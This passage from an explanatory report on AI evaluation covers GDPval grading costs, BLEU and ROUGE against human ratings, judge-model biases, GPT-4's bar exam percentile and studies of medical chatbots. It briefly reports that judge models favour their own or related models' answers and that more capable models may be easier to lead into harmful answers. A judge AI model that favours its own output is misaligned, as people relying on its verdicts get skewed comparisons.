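Two graders who make the same choice have an agreement of 1. If one chooses a win and the other a tie, their agreement is 0.5. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, agreement between human graders was 71%, and agreement between human graders and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 was 66%.

The difference is larger than it looks, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50%. People score 21 points above that 50%, and the automatic grader scores 16 points above it. The automatic grader also agreed less with people about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to favour their own output. People agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's. As models improve, the graders' choices become harder and less consistent.

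Human grading is also expensive. A review took an average of 109 minutes and cost about $86 at median wages, while the original task took an expert 404 minutes. Each model produced three answers to each of the 220 tasks, and three people graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 reviews per model. At the average rate, these would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000, though graders who already know a task are probably faster. With FrontierCode, most of the human work is done only once, when maintainers write the criteria.

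By the same figures, reviewing and redoing GPT-5's work uses up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks in roughly four and a half minutes, about 90 times faster than the experts. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result and 404 minutes redoing each of the 61% that are not better than the human version, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

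In the 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the remaining losses may be disagreements between graders. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings preferred the model's work. A win or tie shows only that the work was at least as good as one expert's version, and an employer might reject both.

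Like the maintainers' study, GDPval is limited because it gives the model one attempt and no chance to ask questions. Its tasks come with all the necessary background, which real assignments often lack. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. On the full requests, a general prompt to check files for errors before handing them in raised its win rate by five points, so some of its failures were easy to fix.

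OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tests whether GDPval predicts what people do with a model. It compares how much GPT-5.6 improved on each type of work with how much more often business users in that field chose OpenAI's most advanced models. The correlation across 19 kinds of department was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero.

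## Summaries and chat answers: automatic scores compared with human ratings

GDPval relies on skilled people to read every piece of work, which is expensive. Researchers in translation and summarisation faced the same problem long before today's chatbots, so they devised formulas that score a text automatically. To test whether a formula can replace human raters, they compare its scores with human ratings of the same texts.

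### BLEU and ROUGE: counting shared words

BLEU is a formula for scoring machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) assume in *BLEU* that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation, called a *reference*. The formula counts how many of the translation's words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words (*n-grams*), also occur in a reference. In one example, a good English translation of a Chinese sentence shares 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 two-word runs with at least one of three references. A poor translation shares 8 of its 14 words and 1 of its 13 two-word runs.

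Without further rules, a system could score well on nonsense. BLEU therefore counts a word no more often than it occurs in any one reference. The translation "the the the the the the the" gets 2/7 rather than 7/7 if "the" occurs at most twice in a reference. Translations that are too short lose points, because the two words "of the" could otherwise get a perfect score. If *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of matching *n*-word runs over the whole test, *c* the total length of the translations and *r* the total length of the closest references, then

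$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human ratings for three commercial translation systems and two human translators. The correlation was 0.99 with ratings by native English speakers and 0.96 with ratings by native Chinese speakers. But these correlations rest on only five translators, and the two people scored 0.19 and 0.26 on BLEU, well above the best machine's 0.09. Almost any sensible measure would separate the people from the machines. More impressively, BLEU also ranked the two closest machines in the same order as the raters did.

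ROUGE applies the same idea to summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word runs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If *m* is the number of matches, and *c* and *r* are the numbers of words (or runs) in the summary and the reference, the usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

Suppose two models summarise a news story about a city's decision to keep its library. The reference summary is "The city council rejected the plan to close the library."

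| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city council approved the plan to close the library. | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Councillors voted to keep the library open. | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The first summary is false but shares nine of its ten words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10) = 0.90. The second is true but shares only "to", "the" and "library", so it scores 2 × 3 / (7 + 10) = 0.35.

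Extra references make such accidents less likely, since another person might have written "voted to keep". But people's summaries vary a lot. *References Matter* (2025), a study from Munich and Utrecht, scored human summaries of news articles against other people's summaries of the same articles. On one dataset, the human summaries averaged only 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L.

### What SummEval found

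*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared these formulas with human ratings on a large scale. Sixteen models summarised 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the summary agrees with the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of content).

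For each formula, the team ranked the models by average score and compared this ranking with the one from the experts' ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau for some of the formulas and for two simple measures that use no reference.

| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
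| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Length of the summary | -0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

If there are no ties, two rankings with a tau of *τ* agree on a share (1 + *τ*)/2 of all pairs of models. ROUGE-1 therefore agreed with the experts on about 76% of pairs for consistency and about 62% for coherence, where chance agreement would be 50%. The conditions were favourable, because every article had eleven reference summaries, while most datasets have one per article.

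Even the 76% is hard to interpret, because the length of copied passages predicted consistency better than ROUGE-1 did. A summary that copies whole sentences rarely contradicts its source. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the formulas did well on consistency because most of the models copied heavily. If so, ROUGE would be a much weaker check on a model that writes in its own words, as in the library example. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) warns more generally that a formula can correlate highly with ratings of a quality without measuring that quality.

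The original references were also poor. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, but gave 4.16 to summaries that were just the article's first three sentences. Many of the references were bullet points from a news site joined together, sometimes with links to other stories mixed in, so a model that imitated them closely would have written worse summaries.

The correlations are imprecise as well. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, report a 95% confidence interval of -0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and SummEval's relevance ratings. They also note that SummEval includes some very good and some very bad models, which are easy to rank, but researchers usually need to compare a new model with a slightly worse one. In the papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 points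 on ROUGE-1. Among pairs of models whose scores were that close, ROUGE's ranking had almost no correlation with people's.

### When better summaries scored lower

Even large differences in ROUGE can disagree with human preference. Earlier studies had found that a difference of five points or more did reflect what people preferred, but this did not hold for GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could summarise an article from a plain instruction. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3 with models trained on standard summarisation datasets. GPT-3 scored about seven ROUGE-L points lower on average, but people clearly preferred its summaries.

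For the human comparison, the researchers used 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, chosen because they were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Three people read the summaries of each article and chose the best and worst, judging only by what they would like to see when browsing the web. One of the trained models had learned to copy sentences and pack in names and figures, like the summaries in its training data. GPT-3 had not learned that style, which lowered its ROUGE scores.

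Despite this, 79% of the recent summarisation papers surveyed for *References Matter* used ROUGE. The study also tested ROUGE and similar formulas on summaries of 48 documents, from 12 genres, by four language models, including Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Three master's students rated the summaries. The formulas' scores for single summaries had little or no correlation with these ratings, partly because there was little variation to predict. Every model averaged between 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 on every quality, often above the human-written references.

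### Ranking models and picking the better answer

Correlation can mean two things here. *System-level correlation* measures how closely the order of models by average score matches their order by average human rating. *Answer-level correlation* measures whether, among answers to the same question or summaries of the same article, the ones people prefer get higher scores. Researchers calculate it separately for each question or article and then average the results.

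In this invented example, three models each summarise four articles. Each cell gives the human rating out of 5, followed by the ROUGE score out of 100.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 4 / 40 | 3 / 30 | 2 / 35 |
| Article 2 | 3 / 40 | 4 / 30 | 2 / 35 |
| Article 3 | 4 / 35 | 2 / 40 | 3 / 30 |
| Article 4 | 4 / 35 | 3 / 40 | 2 / 30 |
| Average | 3.75 / 37.5 | 3.00 / 35.0 | 2.25 / 32.5 |

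Average human ratings and average ROUGE scores both rank A first, B second and C third, so the system-level tau is 1. But each article gives three pairs of summaries to compare, and ROUGE scores match human ratings on only six of the twelve pairs. The answer-level tau is therefore 0, which means ROUGE is no better than chance at picking the better of two summaries of the same article.

This can happen because errors on single answers partly cancel in the average. Papineni and colleagues said from the start that BLEU needed to match human judgement only over a whole test. If every reference translation uses "economy of East Asia", a translation with the equally good "East Asian economy" loses points, but they expected such losses to affect all systems about equally.

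Real formulas show the same pattern in a milder form. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) includes results for BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning instead of spelling. When people rated news summaries against a reference, one version of BERTScore had a tau of 0.78 for systems and 0.40 for single summaries. With two other ways of collecting human ratings, its tau for systems was slightly negative. So the agreement also depends on what the raters are asked to judge.

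A high system-level correlation is enough for a leaderboard, but not for automatically picking the best of several drafts or identifying which answers a model got wrong.

### Four Llama 2 models, 160 benchmark scores and 2,104 raters

BLEU and ROUGE compare texts, but most benchmarks for chat models, such as MMLU, test knowledge or reasoning, so their scores are less obviously related to how people rate a conversation. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, found that these scores often do correlate with human ratings.

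The team, mostly from Meta, tested the four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Paid raters compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The requests ranged from soup recipes to career advice and code. The 2,104 raters judged 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, with at least three raters for each comparison. The team averaged these ratings within 55 categories. It also ran the models on standard benchmarks, which gave 160 scores per model, and correlated each benchmark score with the average human rating in each category across the four models.

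Most of the correlations were high. The benchmarks that followed the human ratings best included several MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology, and tests of common sense and reading comprehension. MMLU could evidently still rank these models despite its faulty items. This is plausible because errors in a few per cent of the items matter little when models differ widely in ability. Another benchmark that predicted the ratings well tested whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual behaviour, which users would also want.

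But in two categories, open question answering and language assistance (help with grammar, for example), human ratings had almost no correlation with most benchmarks. This was surprising for open question answering, since some of the benchmarks test it. The correlation was negative for safety and for two sets of prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor.

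The study is evidence against the claim that benchmarks are a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. It used many raters and realistic requests, and the benchmark scores agreed with the ratings in most categories. A developer choosing between a small and a large version of the same model would usually have made the same choice from the benchmarks as from the ratings, at much lower cost.

But a correlation over four models is very uncertain. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about -0.45 to almost 1. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures will rank them identically about 4% of the time. Among 160 × 55 = 8,800 pairs of measures, about 370 would match perfectly by chance.

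Model size can explain why most of the correlations were high, which luck cannot easily do. The four models had similar training and differed mainly in size, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Any two abilities that improve with size will correlate even if neither depends on the other, just as children's shoe size correlates with their reading ability because both increase with age. To separate out the effect of size, researchers would need models with similar overall ability but different strengths, preferably from several companies. Buyers also find such models the hardest to choose between.

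The small number of models also limits the study's other analyses. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models, and most predictions came close. But for the two middle-sized models, a guess between the ratings of the next smaller and next larger models would often be close too. They also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for the pattern of correlations, but four models cannot produce more than three, because subtracting the average leaves only three independent differences between them. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the sample is small and the results may not carry over to other models.

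### Judge models and their biases

A judge model can recognise a correct answer even when it shares no words with any reference. Its prompt contains the user's request, one or two answers, and instructions. The judge either rates a single answer, often against a list of criteria, or picks the better of two.

MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, was an early test of this method. Its makers also introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. *Testing the Testers* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result made judge models popular. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites the result as support for using judge models to screen answers before human review, but notes that it doesn't show that they are reliable for every subject or set of criteria.

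Judges also have biases that people do not share to the same degree. One is *position bias*, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. *Testing the Testers* reports that some judges preferred the first answer up to 75% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to count a tie if the verdict changes. Position bias then adds noise to the result but does not favour either model.

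Swapping the order of the answers does not correct *length bias*, because the longer answer is longer in either position. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave judges that can read both text and images a choice between an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. The added words swayed the judges even more than a change of order did. But longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete. To separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded some answers and cut others short. Three of its five judges favoured length whatever the content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o marked down padding but still preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

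Many LLM judges also favour their own answers or those of closely related models. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts this effect at 10–25%, and *MM-JudgeBias* found it in all three models it examined. In *Judging the Judges*, however, some judges preferred one company's answers to another's, but not always those from their own model family. A judge that rates its own answers highly is not always biased, because a strong model may have written the better answer. Checking for bias therefore requires comparing the judge's preferences with people's preferences on the same answers.

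Using several judge models from different companies reduces a bias that only one of them has, but not a bias they all share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked judges and people to rate how wordy various answers were. The judges' ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. The judges may have taken the question more literally, but the study also found that their ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

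*PromptOps* (2026) adds that a more capable judge does not necessarily get rid of these problems.

### How far people agree with one another

An agreement rate of 80% sounds mediocre for a judge model, but its meaning depends on how often people agree. Suppose each pair of answers has a better one, and each rater independently picks it with probability *q*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

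$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If people agree 81% of the time, *q* is about 0.89, so a perfect judge, which always picked the better answer, would agree with a single rater only 89% of the time. The rater's mistakes in the other 11% would be counted as the judge's. A study with one rating per pair cannot show that any judge is better than this, and a judge that scored much higher would probably have learned the rater's personal habits.

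Using more raters raises the limit. On the same assumptions, the majority of three people is right about 97% of the time, which makes it easier to tell a good judge from a perfect one. But if people disagree because they want different things, there is no single better answer for the majority to identify.

Disagreement between raters also makes it easier for a flawed judge to appear as reliable as a human rater. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on this effect. Suppose people always agree on half of the pairs and are evenly split on the other half. Two people then agree 75% of the time. A judge that is right on every clear pair but always picks the longer answer on the others also agrees with a person 75% of the time.

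If that judge compares two equally good models, one of which always writes longer answers, each model wins half of the clear pairs, but the wordier one wins all the unclear ones. The judge therefore gives the wordier model 75% of the wins, while people would give it 50%. With ROUGE, random errors on single answers could cancel in the average, but this judge's errors all favour the same model, so averaging over more questions does not remove them.

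The limit also applies to rankings of models. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that if the same kind of raters had judged a different sample of 100 articles, their ranking and SummEval's human ranking would have a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. Even an excellent formula could therefore have a tau well below 1.

Better procedures can make raters more consistent. In SummEval, agreement between the experts' first ratings was only 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts then reviewed their largest disagreements while seeing each other's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that gain came from correcting mistakes, and some may have come from raters adjusting their scores to match their colleagues'.

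Human ratings also depend on who the raters are. The crowd workers in SummEval had an agreement of 0.49 with one another, slightly better than the experts in their first round. Yet the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' final ones. The experts gave one summary a low score for fluency because it contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", while the crowd workers marked it down for factual consistency, although its facts were right. An automatic grader that reproduced the experts' ratings exactly would have shown almost no correlation with human judgement if it had been tested against the crowd's ratings.

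## Bar and medical exams: what a human test measures in a model

Thousands of people take professional exams, so a developer who gives one to a model can report the model's rank among human candidates. Many readers conclude from a high rank that the model could do the job, because they would conclude the same about a person.

For people, that conclusion is often reasonable. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so a candidate who can analyse a contract under time pressure can usually also read a client's letter, notice what is missing and ask about it. A candidate also cannot learn the answer to every question an examiner might set, so someone who gets 150 of 200 new questions right probably knows about three-quarters of the rest of the course.

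A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, including textbooks, practice papers and perhaps the exam questions themselves. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argues that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam "open-book". GPT-4's abilities were also not related to each other as a person's are. By OpenAI's figures, it ranked around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers, but between the 8th and 22nd on an English literature exam for school students. Examiners don't test skills that every human candidate has, so an exam will not show when a model lacks one of them.

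### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Half of the marks in the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the written half, for a total of 298, which is above the most common pass mark of 270.

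The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it calculated GPT-4's. Martínez traced the likely source to a footnote in a draft paper by the legal researchers who ran the simulated exam. They had used a chart from a recent sitting. In Illinois, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile in February 2019, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. On the July 2018 chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

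July candidates also include people retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time candidates. He assumed that they follow a normal distribution with an average of 287.6, based on official data, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. If Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the average, the share of first-time candidates below GPT-4 is

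$$\Phi\left(\frac{298 - 287.6}{35}\right) = \Phi(0.30) \approx 0.62$$

About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and fail. GPT-4 therefore outscores (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 45%, of those who pass. Martínez's tables give the same figure, although his abstract gives about 48%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
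| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and the right row depends on the claim. For a comparison with new law graduates, first-time candidates are the natural group. For a comparison with lawyers, Martínez prefers candidates who passed, but excluding those who failed automatically lowers the percentile. A model with exactly 270 points would come last among those who passed, although it would have beaten 31% of first-time candidates. Candidates also gain little by scoring far above the pass mark, so the percentile is a poor guide to who would make the better lawyer.

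The essay score is less certain than the multiple-choice score. Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each question and first practise on 30 essays to make their marks consistent. GPT-4's essays were graded by lawyers from the research team, who reported no marking guide. They compared the essays with "good" answers published by Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. The lawyers also knew at first that they were grading a model. They later gave samples to independent lawyers who did not know this, and whose marks were at least as high. That reduces the worry about bias but does not replace the official marking guide. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the essays, but it would still pass the exam easily.

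The prompt also affected GPT-4's score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, the model's accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 75.7% originally. It fell to 70.9% when he asked GPT-4 only to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time candidates who passed, the lower score is at the 48th percentile and the higher one at the 82nd.

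VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the lower percentile. But Martínez agrees that GPT-4 passed and that it improved greatly on GPT-3.5, which he places at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates.

### What a human baseline needs

A *human baseline* is people's result on the same test as a model, used for comparison. Since the bar exam dispute, researchers have set out what developers should disclose about one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Developers should also describe the test conditions, such as which resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why.

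Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to disclose that its comparison group consisted largely of people who had already failed the exam, and that official graders had marked the human essays but not GPT-4's. The comparison would still have been unfair, but readers could have corrected for these problems.

A fair comparison also requires grading human work the same way as the model's. METR did this when it had maintainers review human-written fixes alongside the models' patches.

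### Members of the public with a medical question

Even a perfect baseline compares a model with people who take the exam alone. Many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice have no medical training, and the result depends on what they tell it and what they do with the answer. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with Payne and other colleagues in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through everyday medical scenarios.

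Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two scenarios and, for each one, chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used different models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

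The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which would mean a rate of about 47% if the rate with a model was one third. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing, and the control group did about as well.

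Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important details in their first message, and only seven of them added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants left at least half of those suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested about two conditions in a typical conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions in the final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

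The models also made mistakes of their own. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when given the full scenario, the models were much worse at choosing what to do than at naming a condition.

### Whether exam scores or simulated patients predicted the result

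To compare these results with exam scores, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above the 60% that human candidates need to pass. But a model's MedQA score on a topic had little relation to how well participants using that model did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

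Noise could partly explain the lack of a relation between MedQA scores and participants' success at naming conditions. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned brain haemorrhage. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 16 points on six questions, so even a real relation would be hard to see. The gap between the two measures is more convincing, because MedQA scores were higher than participants' success rates for all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

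Developers could also replace the participants with a second model that plays the patient, which is much cheaper. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o do this in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. On the same scenarios, their success at naming conditions did not predict real people's success, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related to real people's.

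Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told models to answer exam questions as a weak student would. GPT-5's accuracy on medical licensing questions fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. A model that cannot set its knowledge aside may likewise play a patient unrealistically well, because it knows which symptoms to mention.

### Objections and newer evidence

The age of the models is a serious limitation. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model may ask better questions, explain its advice more clearly or recommend the right course of action more often. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. The study is good evidence that exam scores did not predict users' success with those models, but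 weak evidence of how useful today's models are to patients.

The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 and read a description, so they may have tried less hard than worried patients would. The same is true of the control group, so this can't easily explain why that group did better. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models alone and people with models, because an answer counted as correct if it named at least one relevant condition. This favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

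In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real cases from the hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the team graded diagnoses at three points, from the patient's first assessment to admission. An article from *Science*, reposted by Human Progress, reports that in early emergency cases the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, against 50% to 55% for physicians. This is much better evidence of diagnostic skill than an exam, but the model worked from information the hospital's staff had already gathered.

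Microsoft tested whether AI could gather the information needed for a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, directs several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, and it chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals only what the system requests.

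The final version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

In the early version, 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The final version had a better human baseline. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. MAI-DxO still led by 47 points when physicians had these materials, compared with 61 when they did not. But these physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually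 give such difficult cases to specialists or teams.

Part of the 83% also comes from the models inside the system. The early version reports that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of ready-made models by 11 points on average. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the later improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

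MAI-DxO addresses part of the problem found in the Oxford study, because it asks for missing details instead of waiting for the patient to offer them. But the gatekeeper answers from a complete file. A real patient may misunderstand the question, forget a symptom or ignore the advice, and the Oxford study's simulated patients predicted such behaviour poorly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation also did not measure patients' health afterwards. Park reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess have begun a study with real patients.

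### Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

Unless people and models find roughly the same questions hard, a model that answers a question most medical students fail may not be able to answer the ones they find easy.

Li and colleagues tested this on four exams for which they had difficulty ratings from real test-takers. For the US medical licensing exam, for instance, more than 300 students had tried each of the 667 questions. The team gave the questions to 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for language models.

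The correlation between how hard questions were for people and for models was 0.13 for the medical exam, 0.39 for the maths section of the SAT (a US college admission test), and about 0.3 for two tests of reading and language. If difficulties are roughly normally distributed, 0.39 means that when one maths question is harder for people than another, it is also harder for models about 63% of the time. For the medical questions, the figure is 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

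A question's difficulty for students made little difference to the models on the medical exam, but it mattered more in SAT maths. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of all medical questions. In SAT maths, the figures were 32.2% for the hardest third and 54.6% for all questions.

The medical correlation probably understates how closely the two kinds of difficulty are related. For three-quarters of the questions, more than 90% of the 21 models (at least 19) answered correctly, so the difficulty estimate depends on whether zero, one or two models failed. That is too little variation to rank hundreds of questions reliably. A larger group of weaker models might show a stronger relation.

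*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites studies in which models reproduced much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty on some tests but not on others. It also cites a 1,031-question Brazilian exam on which ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for people.

Humans and models also find different things difficult when grading students' work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer grading studies, found that human graders' agreement on a question did not predict how well a model would grade it. People disagree when a question or marking guide is unclear, while models often have trouble with children's spelling. Because these studies tested grading rather than answering, they support the exam results only indirectly.

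### What "PhD level" can mean

Two test-takers with the same score can have different abilities, so a model that scores as well as people with doctorates on some test may not have the same abilities as they do. Companies and journalists still often describe such a model as "PhD level" because of its score.

Suppose a test has 50 questions that people find easy and 50 that they find hard. An expert gets 48 of the easy ones and 22 of the hard ones right, while a model gets 35 of each right. Both score 70%. On new tests, the expert would score 96% if all the questions were easy and 44% if all were hard, while the model would score 70% on both. Assuming the model performs like the expert would overestimate its score on the easy test and underestimate it on the hard one.

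This example assumes no correlation between the two kinds of difficulty. With a moderate correlation, such as the 0.39 in SAT maths, a model will usually do worse on a large set of questions that people find hard than on a large set they find easy, but how people did on a single question doesn't reliably predict the model's answer to it. With a correlation near 0.13, human difficulty is a poor guide even to which of two large sets the model will do worse on.

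At most 1.3% of the exam questions in Li and colleagues' study were easy for people but answered wrongly by most of the models. A developer who looked only at exam questions would therefore have little reason to expect surprising failures. But exams contain few tasks like the one in the Oxford study, where a model had to get the important symptoms from someone who did not know which ones mattered. Good doctors do this every day, and a "PhD level" result on a written test is no evidence that a model can do it. Failing at that task also would not show that the model cannot diagnose a rare disease from a complete file.

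## GSM8K: measuring how far models are fitted to a public test

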